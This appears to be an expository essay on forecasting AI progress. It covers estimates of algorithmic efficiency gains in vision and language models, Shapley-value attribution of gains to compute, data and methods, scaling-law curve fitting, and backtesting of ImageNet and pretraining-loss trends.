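Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In the equations, compute is expressed in multiples of AlexNet's and data in multiples of ImageNet's 1.28 million images. For AlexNet, both logarithms are zero, and the predicted accuracy is σ(0.889) × σ(1.783), or about 61%. Because the two terms multiply, a shortage of either compute or data can limit accuracy.

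The halving time follows from the second equation. Doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2 = 0.107 to C, and each year adds 0.159. Better methods therefore take 0.107/0.159 = 0.67 years, or eight months, to raise C as much as doubling the compute does. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equations to many random resamples of their data, the halving time averaged nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. The interval includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, so the two studies are consistent.

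They write that methods expand the compute budget by about 101% a year. This is a growth rate on a logarithmic scale, so the budget grows by a factor of e^1.01, or about 2.7, each year rather than doubling.

The equations use the calendar year to represent every improvement in method, with no separate terms for ResNets or transformers, so the year also picks up anything else that got better over time. Data enters only as a count of images, so gains from choosing better images or cleaning labels are counted as gains from methods. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that methods improved at a constant pace, and say their data are too thin to test this. Quite different sets of estimates fitted the data almost equally well, which is one reason the interval is so wide.

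### Sharing out the credit

To divide an improvement among its causes, Erdil and Besiroglu use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain. The difficulty is that the contribution of one cause depends on what has already changed. ResNet-50 came 3.2 years after AlexNet, used about 7.5 times the training compute and trained on the same number of images. Putting these numbers into the fitted equations gives four predictions:

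| Methods of | Compute of | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 60.7% |
| 2015 | AlexNet | 69.2% |
| 2012 | ResNet-50 | 65.8% |
| 2015 | ResNet-50 | 73.1% |

Updating the methods first adds 8.5 points, and the extra compute then adds 3.9. In the reverse order, compute adds 5.1 points and methods add 7.3. The Shapley value averages each cause's contribution over all possible orders, which gives 7.9 points for methods and 4.5 for compute, or 64% and 36% of the gain. Erdil and Besiroglu report shares of 64.9% and 35.1%. With three causes, the same procedure averages over six orders.

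| Step | Methods | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | no change |
| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-H/14 | 35.2% | 43.4% | 21.4% |

Epoch AI, the research group that Erdil and Besiroglu belonged to, summarizes the study as attributing roughly 45% of progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. This often-repeated split covers progress since AlexNet, but the eight-year record starts later, with ResNets. Between ResNets and ViT-H/14, algorithms account for only about a third of the gain and data for a fifth. A forecaster extending the record from December 2015 should use the later split.

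The shares also won't necessarily hold in the future. Compute has a large share partly because companies increased it so fast, and its share will shrink if they stop. Forecasters therefore need to know how fast each factor grew, so they can vary those rates one at a time.

### Rerunning old systems with new methods

A more controlled approach is to take an old system, keep its size and data fixed, and train it with newer methods. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy did this with a network from 1989 that read handwritten digits from postal codes. Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained it for three days on a workstation, using 7,291 tiny images, and it misread 102 of 2,007 test digits. Karpathy's laptop repeated the training in about 90 seconds. The original images appear to be lost, so he shrank digits from a later collection to the same size, and his copy made 82 errors. He then added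 newer methods one after another:

| Change | Errors |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 82 |
| Modern loss function for classification | 87 |
| Newer rule for updating the weights (AdamW) | 72 |
| Random shifts of the training images by one pixel | 43 |
| Dropout, and max(0, x) in place of the S-shaped function | 32 |

Better methods alone cut the errors by about 60%. They made training almost four times as long, but Karpathy found that longer training alone did not substantially help the old network. He also trained on seven times as many digits, which brought the errors down to 54 with the old methods and 24 with the new ones. Averaging over the two orders in which methods and data could be added, as in the Shapley calculation, attributes 40 of the 58 errors removed to methods and 18 to data.

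He could not get much further without a larger network. A miniature vision transformer of about the same size did worse than the convolutional one. Other modern ideas, such as residual connections, mostly help networks far larger than anyone could have trained in 1989. The same method can therefore be useless or a large advance, depending on the computing power available.

Karpathy then applied the same lessons to the 33 years from 2022 to 2055. He expected the networks of 2055 to be basically the same as those of 2022, except that models and datasets would both be around ten million times larger. A personal device would train the best model of 2022 in about a minute. Changing details of the methods would roughly halve that model's errors, more data would help modestly, and further gains would need bigger computers. Most people would ask a very large network, in English, to do a task rather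 than train one themselves.

Most of these predictions project forward the changes seen in one case study of one easy task, so they are better read as a thought experiment than as a forecast with a known margin of error. They also assume a lot about hardware. If training compute grows with model size times dataset size, it has to rise by a factor of 10¹⁴, doubling every eight and a half months for 33 years. The prediction that people will give models tasks in English needed much less time, since GPT-3 already took its tasks from a prompt in 2020.

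In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, a follow-up to the experiment, Karpathy argues that computing infrastructure and software had limited deep learning for decades. LeCun would have recognised most of AlexNet in 1989. Karpathy gives much of the credit for AlexNet to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster, built image search and set up the online marketplace where people checked the labels. Their work is hard to divide among compute, data and methods because it contributed to all three.

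### Retraining ResNet-50

ResNet-50 offers a similar test on a more demanding task. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) left the network unchanged and improved only its training. Their recipe blends pairs of training images or pastes part of one into another, and trains the network to recognise both objects. It also uses a newer rule for updating the weights, with a step size that shrinks smoothly. Top-1 accuracy rose to 80.4%, from 76.1% for a widely used earlier version. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gain, because scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.1 points across 100 runs with different random seeds, using a version of the recipe half as long.

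The best run made 600 passes through the training images and the older recipe made 90, so part of the 4.3-point gain came from compute. A shorter run of the new recipe made 100 passes with images 160 pixels wide instead of 224. It used a little over half the arithmetic of the old recipe and reached 78.1%, so at least two of the 4.3 points came from better methods. The best run gained the other 2.3 points using about twelve times as much arithmetic as the shorter run.

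ConvNeXt-Tiny, a slightly larger network from 2022, scores 82.5%, which is 6.4 points above the older ResNet-50 figure. Retraining the ResNet with a newer recipe closes about two-thirds of that gap. Comparing designs that were each trained with the recipe of their day therefore attributes gains to the newer design that the old one could have had too. Giving every network the same recipe is not entirely fair either, because recipes suit some networks better than others. For example, a 152-layer ResNet gained another 0.6 points when Wightman and colleagues distorted its training images more and switched off more of its layers at random during training.

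### The same estimate for language

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the statistical approach to text. They collected results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on predicting the next word in standard collections of text. They fitted a scaling law, a formula relating a model's error to its size and training data, in which both inputs become more effective each year. After comparing about 90 versions of the formula on models left out of the fit, they estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Compute still contributed more to the gains than better methods did, because it had grown even faster.

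The central estimates are thus almost the same, nine months for vision and eight for language. If they are right, faster progress in methods does not explain why language seemed to move so much faster than vision.

However, methods may not improve smoothly. Hernandez and Brown found that the computing power needed to train a translation model to a given standard fell 61-fold in the three years up to the transformer, halving every six months. A rate that includes the switch to the transformer may be a poor guide to the years after it.

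*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, lists three other estimates for language, with similar halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. Their agreement offers limited reassurance, because one is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and studies of past models can share the same flaws. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) points out that companies choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. If the teams with the best methods also run the largest models, a fitted equation credits compute or data with some of the progress that came from methods, though the bias can also run in the opposite direction.

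Anson Ho, the language study's first author, addressed this criticism in a 2026 review for Epoch AI. He concedes that, because of this problem, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than his team estimated. Updated data had already widened the estimate's 95% interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

Estimates for recent models are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes models from 2023 to 2025 and draws a line through those that reached a given level of capability with the least compute. The compute needed fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. This rate describes catching up with models that already exist, and one way to do that with little compute is distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. The count usually leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. DistilBERT, for instance,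 kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

Trend lines fitted to so few models can also be badly misleading. Ho notes in the review that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

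### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates assume that a better method reduces the computing power needed by the same factor in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small transformers with newer components removed one at a time, such as the update rule or the way the network encodes word order. Most of the changes they measured reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the move away from recurrent networks, the changes reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with 21.7 if the separate savings are multiplied. Ho and colleagues' rate implies a total reduction by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

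Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks before 2017, at several sizes. The transformer's error fell faster as compute grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to the largest training runs of 2023 suggests that switching from an LSTM to an early transformer would cut the compute needed by a factor of 352.

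Another change of this kind came in 2022, when researchers learned that they had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Correcting the balance only slightly reduces the computing power needed for a small training run, but cuts it about 3.7-fold for a large one. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct. For a small run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate a total gain of only about 20-fold.

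Under these conditions there is no single rate of progress. Anson Ho (2024), in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, had already asked whether to measure the extra compute an old method needs to match a new one, or the compute a new method saves in matching an old one. If savings grow with scale, the first figure is larger. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern transformers that differ only in size, each trained with more compute than the one before. Their efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to a slightly simpler transformer. A forecaster using the LSTM as a baseline would therefore report rapid algorithmic progress, even though nobody had invented anything new.

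The main weakness of the study is how far it extrapolates. Its largest models had about 29 million parameters, and Ho's review puts the step from its experiments to the frontier at about five orders of magnitude. If better tuning helped the LSTMs at large sizes, much of the gap could close. The result also depends on how steep the curves are, though the two changes still account for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues vary the difference in steepness by 25%. The study stops at 2023 and includes no experiments on data. Unlike the older estimates, though, it explains how such modest-looking design changes could together reduce the computing power needed by a factor of thousands.

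### Better data

Data may explain much of the rest. A model that trains on better text needs less compute, and most of these estimates count that saving as algorithmic progress. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of the progress came from better data, although he sees new methods contributing more recently. Ho's review finds the argument partly persuasive. It compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. At a tenfold gain each year, the later model should be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs are too similar for that to be plausible.

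Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, addressed this dispute by measuring the effects of text and training recipes separately. They took a public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on the combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Over the six years, better text reduced the compute needed for a given score on ten fairly easy tests by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

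The two factors multiply to 44, but the combined saving was only about 15-fold in six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Savings measured one at a time overstate the total, as they did in the experiments with transformer components. Patel and Han also warn that careful selection of text probably matters more for small models, which have little capacity to waste. They think better designs were valuable mainly because they made it possible to do huge training runs without breakdowns, a benefit that a test on small models cannot show.

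Computer vision has no equally clean experiment, but data quality clearly mattered there too. DINOv2 trained on 142 million selected images, and CLIP's captions contained more information than labels from a list of 1,000 categories.

### Efficiency over ten years

The estimates are easier to compare as yearly factors:

| Source | Basis | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | vision, AlexNet's score, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
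| Erdil and Besiroglu | vision, 124 networks | 2.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | language, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | language, large runs compared with an LSTM, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
| MIRI | catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |

Even without the last row, the differences become very large over a decade. If the computing power needed for training halves every nine months, Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimate, training becomes about 10,000 times more efficient in ten years. Their interval runs from four to 25 months, which gives a gain of anywhere from a billionfold to 28-fold, so a projection based only on the central estimate leaves out most of the uncertainty.

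The finding about scale means that a forecaster cannot set the growth of compute and the growth of efficiency independently. In the comparison of transformers with an LSTM, efficiency grew 63% a year while compute grew about fourfold a year. If compute only doubled each year, the same relation would give efficiency growth of about 27%. Over ten years, efficiency would then improve 11-fold instead of 130-fold, in addition to the loss from slower growth in compute itself. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which investment in compute also produces better methods.

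The way laboratories use their computers is evidence for that route. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments and other training that never reached a product. They also cite staff growth of two to three times a year at leading laboratories. Past progress in methods needed rapidly growing amounts of computing power and staff, and a company cannot triple its staff every year for a decade.

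Forecasters can also easily count the same gain twice. Suppose a forecaster measures how today's transformers improve with compute and extends that curve. The curve already includes the transformer's advantage at large scale, so multiplying the compute by an efficiency trend measured against older networks adds that advantage again. It is safer to measure efficiency against current models and add only what new methods and better data would contribute at the same compute.

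That contribution could still be large. Ho notes in his review that capabilities improved in the year before it appeared without much growth in training compute, which scale alone cannot explain. He guesses that efficiency across all stages of training improves tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. For recent years, he gives less weight to scale and more to data, including the practice tasks that companies now build for their models. It is unclear how long such gains can last, because most of the improvement that Patel and Han measured came from selecting better pages from the same stock of web text.

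The newest evidence shows that the pace can also rise. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* disclosed that the average loss of the company's models in predicting a fixed set of unseen data was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company says that the loss fell much faster in 2026, mainly because of long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly because AI now automates some of the work. OpenAI did not say how much each factor contributed, so forecasters cannot yet tell how much of the faster pace would last if spending slowed.

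## Fitting a curve to past results and testing where it fails

A forecaster can extend a record by fitting a curve that relates past scores to something easier to predict, such as the date or the amount of training compute. Several kinds of curve usually fit the same results about equally well but diverge when extended into the future. For ImageNet, the curves below put the error rate at the end of 2026 anywhere from almost zero to 9%.

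### Four candidate curves

The simplest candidate is a straight line in time. Because accuracy stops at 100%, forecasters often draw it through the logarithm of the error rate E:

ln E = a − bt

Here t is the date, and error halves every ln 2 / b years. If a field removes the same share of its remaining errors every year, its results follow a straight line on this scale, even as accuracy flattens near 100%. Results up to 2017 on ImageNet and several smaller image benchmarks rise fairly steadily on it, and at the time it was reasonable to expect steady gains for as long as computing power kept growing.

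A logistic curve is S-shaped:

accuracy = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, t₀ is the date when accuracy reaches half of it, and k sets the steepness. With L at 100%, the logistic curve is a straight line in log-odds. A lower L can represent a limit such as wrong labels. Early results contain almost no information about L, because a logistic curve far below its ceiling looks like exponential growth.

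A power law relates error to an input x, which may be compute, model size or the amount of data:

E = a × x^(−b)

Halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as much of the input. With b = 0.5 that is 4 times as much, and with b = 0.1 it is about 1,000 times.

The last candidate adds irreducible error, the part that remains however large the input grows:

E = E∞ + a × x^(−b)

Only the error above the floor E∞ shrinks, so the curve flattens as it approaches that level.

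A trend in time and a power law in compute can describe the same history. Between ResNet-152 and CoCa, compute doubled every 6.3 months, growing 5,000-fold, while error fell from 21.4% to 9.0%. That gives an exponent of b = 0.10, which includes the effects of better methods and more data, and an error halving time of 6.3 / 0.10 months, or a little over five years. If compute had doubled only once a year, error would have taken about ten years to halve under the same power law. Extending a trend in time therefore assumes that compute will keep growing as fast as before.

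### Scaling laws in vision and language

Power laws became the standard choice after researchers tested them by training many networks that differed only in size or in the amount of training data. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained networks on increasingly large samples of the same datasets. With very little data, a network does no better than guessing. As the data grows, error falls according to a power law, and it should eventually level off at a floor. Theory had mostly suggested exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the measured ones were between 0.07 and 0.35.

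*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld et al., 2019) modeled error as a function of both model size and the amount of data, with a floor below which error could not fall. A formula fitted to small networks and a fraction of the data predicted the errors of much larger runs to within a few percent on average. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found power laws for language that held over many orders of magnitude of compute. It fitted no floor, but noted that the trends must eventually flatten because text is never perfectly predictable.

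Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, fitted the best ImageNet results for vision transformers at each level of compute:

E = 0.09 + 0.26 × (C + 0.01)^(−0.35)

where C is compute in TPUv3 core-days. For language, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

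where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens of training text. This is the work that led developers to train smaller models on more text.

| Study | Quantity that shrinks | Input | Exponent b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | ImageNet top-1 error | images | 0.31 |
| Hestness and colleagues | loss in predicting words | text | 0.07 |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | ImageNet error above a floor | images | 0.75 |
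| Rosenfeld and colleagues | ImageNet error above a floor | model size | 0.61 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | loss in predicting text | compute | 0.050 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | loss in predicting text | parameters | 0.076 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | loss in predicting text | text | 0.095 |
| Zhai and colleagues | ImageNet error above 9% | compute | 0.35 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | loss above 1.69 | parameters | 0.34 |
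| Hoffmann and colleagues | loss above 1.69 | text | 0.28 |

The exponents are much larger in formulas with an error floor because they apply only to the part of the error above it. If that part is small, even a large exponent lowers the total error only slightly. At the 30,000 core-days used to train ViT-G/14, the vision transformer formula gives an error of 9.7%, close to the network's actual 9.55%. A hundred times more compute lowers the formula's result to 9.1%. Without the floor, its exponent of 0.35 would cut the error to a fifth.

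Floors are also hard to estimate, because they lie beyond the data. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered much of Hoffmann and colleagues' data from a plot, refitted the same formula and got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text, the original fit puts the loss 0.25 above the floor, and the new one puts it 0.16 above. The two fits give nearly the same loss for that model, but the new one leaves over a third less room for improvement.

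### Curves that bend

Sometimes the slope itself changes. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proposes a power law with smooth bends. With one bend it is

E = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

The exponent is c₀ well below x = d and c₀ + c₁ well above it, and f sets how gradual the change is. The formula fits many results in vision and language that a simple power law can't, including cases where error rises before it falls again. But it has six adjustable numbers, and the ImageNet record above has only eleven entries. It also can't locate a bend that the data haven't begun to show.

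*Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) argues that forecasters should choose the formula that best predicts larger runs left out of the fit. The formula that follows the known points most closely may extrapolate worse. The ImageNet record contains an example.

### Extending the ImageNet record to 2026

Take the two ends of the main record, 21.4% error for ResNet-152 in December 2015 and 9.0% for CoCa in May 2022. They are 77 months apart, or 6.4 years, and error fell by a factor of 2.38. The halving time is

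6.4 × ln 2 / ln 2.38 = 5.1 years

From May 2022 to the end of 2026 is about 4.6 years, or 0.9 halving times. The projected error is 9.0% × 2^(−0.9), about 4.8%. Other curves give other answers:

| Curve | Error at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Straight line in accuracy | almost 0% |
| Straight line in log-odds | 4.6% |
| Constant halving time | 4.8% |
| Power law with a 9% floor, 100 times the compute of ViT-G/14 | 9.1% |
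| Actual record | 8.9% |

The 8.9% record dates from February 2023. Even OmniVec's doubtful 7.6% is far above the projection. The vision transformer formula, published in June 2021, did much better than the three trends over time, although its floor was slightly too high.

Wrong labels explain much of the miss. If 12% of the labels are wrong, a network would have to match every correct label and about 60% of the wrong ones to reach 4.8% error. Researchers also had less reason to keep trying to improve the scores once the scores stopped meaning much, and extrapolating a trend over time assumes continued effort.

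The slowdown was visible before the test years. Error fell by about 18% a year from the end of 2017 to November 2019, then by 13% a year until January 2021, and by 6% a year until May 2022. Over the rest of the eight-year record it fell by less than 1% a year. An average over the whole period gives the fast years as much weight as the recent slow ones.

A closer fit to past records would not have improved the forecast. Suppose that in January 2021 a forecaster draws two curves through the December 2015 record and the new record of 9.8%. The first has no floor, and the error halves every 4.5 years. The second has a floor of 8.5%, and the error above that floor halves every 1.5 years. The first curve misses the five records in between by 0.8 points on average, and the second misses them by 2.0. But the first projects an error of 3.9% for the end of 2026, while the second projects 8.6%. The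 8.5% floor comes from hindsight. In 2021 the forecaster would have needed evidence other than the past records to prefer the second curve, and the relabelling of 2020 provided some.

### The price of 5% error

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, used fitted curves to estimate what further progress would cost. They drew on 1,058 papers in image classification, object detection and three language tasks. With performance defined as 1/error, they estimated the exponent α in

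compute = constant × performance^α

This α is 1/b in the earlier notation, so a larger α means that the same improvement takes more compute. A rough theoretical argument suggests that α is at least 4. Error falls at best as one over the square root of the number of training examples, so doubling performance takes at least four times the data. If the network has to grow in proportion to its data, and compute is proportional to network size times data, then doubling performance takes at least 4 × 4 = 2⁴ = 16 times the compute.

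The measured exponents were much higher. Thompson and colleagues estimated an exponent of 9 for ImageNet, with a 95% interval from 7 to 13.9, using the computation in a single pass through each network. They put the best error in 2020 at 11.5%, which took 10¹⁴ gigaflops of training (a gigaflop here is a billion operations). Reaching 5% would take 10¹⁹ gigaflops and cost about $100 billion.

That 100,000-fold rise does not follow from an exponent of 9. Going from 11.5% to 5% multiplies performance by 2.3, and 2.3⁹ is only about 1,800. To get 10⁵, the exponent has to be

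5 / log₁₀ 2.3 = 13.8

The paper also gives an exponent of about 14, based on its other measure of compute (the number of processors times their speed times how long they ran). The cost projection must come from this exponent. Combining the headline exponent of 9 with the 2020 starting point would put the compute for 5% error at about a fiftieth of the published figure.

The choice of formula affected the projection more than the exponent did. Thompson and colleagues also fitted an exponential version, and their figures match a curve on which the logarithm of compute rises in proportion to 1/error. Under this version, reaching 5% error takes 10²⁷ gigaflops, a hundred million times the power-law estimate, even though the two versions fit the existing data about equally well.

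In 2022 Thompson and colleagues revised the paper, drawing on 1,527 papers and using a new starting point, CoCa's 9.0% error. The exponent from network operations rose from 9 to about 12, but this measure now covered all of training instead of one pass. The exponent from hardware fell from 14 to 10.8. The new tables also use single operations instead of gigaflops, so the two versions are easy to misread when compared. The table below converts all the power-law estimates to single operations and treats each shortfall from a perfect score as error.

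| Target error | 2020 estimate | 2022 estimate | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 5% | 10²⁸ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 8.9% (2023) |
| COCO object detection, 30% | 10³² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | about 34% (2025) |
| CoNLL 2003, finding names in text, 2% | 10⁵² FLOP | 10³⁹ FLOP | 5.4% (by 2022) |
| SQuAD 1.1, questions about a passage, 2% | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁹ FLOP | 9.4% (by 2022) |
| English–French translation, 30% | 10³² FLOP | none | 53.6% (by 2022) |

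In two years the estimate for ImageNet fell by a factor of 100, and the one for COCO fell by a factor of a billion as the COCO exponent went from around 50 to 16. The SQuAD estimates are not comparable, because the starting error was 4.6% in 2020 and 9.4% in the revision, which counts only exact answers. The revision has no translation estimate, on the grounds that compute varied too little between systems to fit a reliable slope. That makes the 2020 translation figure of 10³² look very uncertain.

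Small samples gave wide ranges elsewhere too. The revision's fit for CoNLL uses 12 models and gives an exponent of 37, with an interval from 20 to 200. Across that interval, cutting error from 5.4% to 2% would take roughly a billion to 10⁸⁶ times as much compute.

Thompson and colleagues expected these targets to stay out of reach without large gains in efficiency, and the ImageNet and COCO targets have. But compute does not seem to be the reason progress on ImageNet stopped. The 10²⁶ FLOP in the revised estimate is no longer an extraordinary amount. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train, which implies that some took at least as much. Developers used their compute to train general models instead of to gain the last few points on ImageNet.

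The 2020 curve was too pessimistic in the short run. Noisy Student reached an error of 11.6% with 12,300 TPUv3 core-days. CoCa reached 9.0% with 10,240 TPUv4 chip-days, which is less than four times as much compute, since a TPUv4 chip is about 4.5 times as fast as a TPUv3 core. The curve's exponent of 14 implies 35 times as much. Better methods made up the difference, as Thompson and colleagues had said they might. They estimated that three years of new methods are worth a tenfold increase in compute.

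The language targets did not cover most of what happened. A forecaster following the SQuAD or translation estimates would have learned nothing about GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from its prompt, let alone the proofs of 2026. BLEU can also give a good translation a bad score, because it compares the wording with human versions and a good translator may choose different words. Even a professional might not reach the 70 points that "30% error" requires.

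Researchers often estimate scaling by shrinking a good network and measuring how much its error rises. Thompson and colleagues point out that if the design works badly when small, the slope looks steep, and extending the curve to larger networks predicts too much improvement. By this method, the NASNet family of networks has an exponent of 5.3. A NASNet with as much compute as one of the largest vision models should therefore reach 6.85% error, more than two percentage points lower than any actual network in 2022. A forecaster should check that the small models in a scaling study were good for their size.

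### Pretraining loss in 2026

A curve fitted to past results can also underestimate later progress. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed the losses of 13 base models, which are trained only to predict the next word. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to these losses, leaving out an internal model. The lines meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

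Over nine months, the old line gives a fall of 0.017 and the new one a fall of 0.117, which would have taken more than five years on the old line. A forecaster who extended the old line at the start of 2026 would have been wrong within a year by more than 0.08, the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The underlying pace may not have changed sevenfold. In a comment in *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw suggests a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. The company's president described the model behind the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw does not claim to know this is right, but calls it the hypothesis to beat.

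The older data fit that account. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. On this view, the 0.022 came from an unusually slow period and the 0.156 from an unusually fast one, so the average over both is the better guide. Loss fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for the OpenAI model that was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. That is a drop of 0.23 in about four years, or 0.06 a year.

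The choice makes a practical difference. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, the three rates give:

| Rate of fall | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 a year, before the break | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.06 a year, average since GPT-3.5 | 1 year | 1.3 years |
| 0.156 a year, since the break | 5 months | 6 months |

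None of these lines can continue for long. At 0.156 a year, loss would reach zero in under five years, which would mean predicting every token of unseen code with certainty. Loss must have a floor above zero, but nobody knows where it is. If the floor were 0.6, a fall from 0.90 to 0.78 would remove 40% of the reducible loss, compared with 13% if the floor were zero. OpenAI expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger gains in ability as models get closer to the floor, so the curve could flatten while the models keep improving quickly.

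There are also doubts about the measurements. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss per token depends on token length, and it is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. The test text is also a small sample from OpenAI's own codebase, and the philosopher Toby Ord has worried that the shape of the curve is an artifact. The tokenizer change can't explain the 2026 break, though, because it came much earlier. Microsoft has since scored one of its own base models on the same text with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, which is far better than GPT-4 and about the level of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

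Loss also leaves out everything that developers do after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for example in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. According to figures from his article reported by IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of 0.902 to 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on a combined index of benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A forecaster watching loss before 2026 would therefore have seen almost no change while models were improving rapidly.

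### How to run a backtest

The data to hold back should be the latest, not a random selection. If a forecaster removes random points from the middle of a record, the curve only has to fill gaps between known results, and almost any smooth curve can do that. It is better to cut the record at several dates, fit the curve to the results before each cut, and predict the same later date every time. Here is the constant halving time, always starting from ResNet-152, with predictions for the end of 2023, when the record stood at 8.9%:

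| Last result used | Halving time | Predicted error | Error if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2017 | 6.2 years | 8.7% | 17.1% |
| Nov 2019 | 4.4 years | 6.1% | 11.6% |
| Jan 2021 | 4.5 years | 6.3% | 9.8% |
| May 2022 | 5.1 years | 7.3% | 9.0% |

The earliest forecast, which used data up to December 2017, was the most accurate by luck. It was too pessimistic about 2018 and 2019 and too optimistic about the years after 2020, and the two errors cancelled. Testing the method with only that cutoff would have made it look excellent.

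The last column shows the forecast if there were no further progress, a baseline that every curve should beat. For forecasts made after 2017, the halving trend does worse than this baseline, slightly worse from November 2019 and much worse from the two later dates. A forecaster who ran this test at the end of 2023 would have had good reason to distrust the trend, without knowing anything about the test years.

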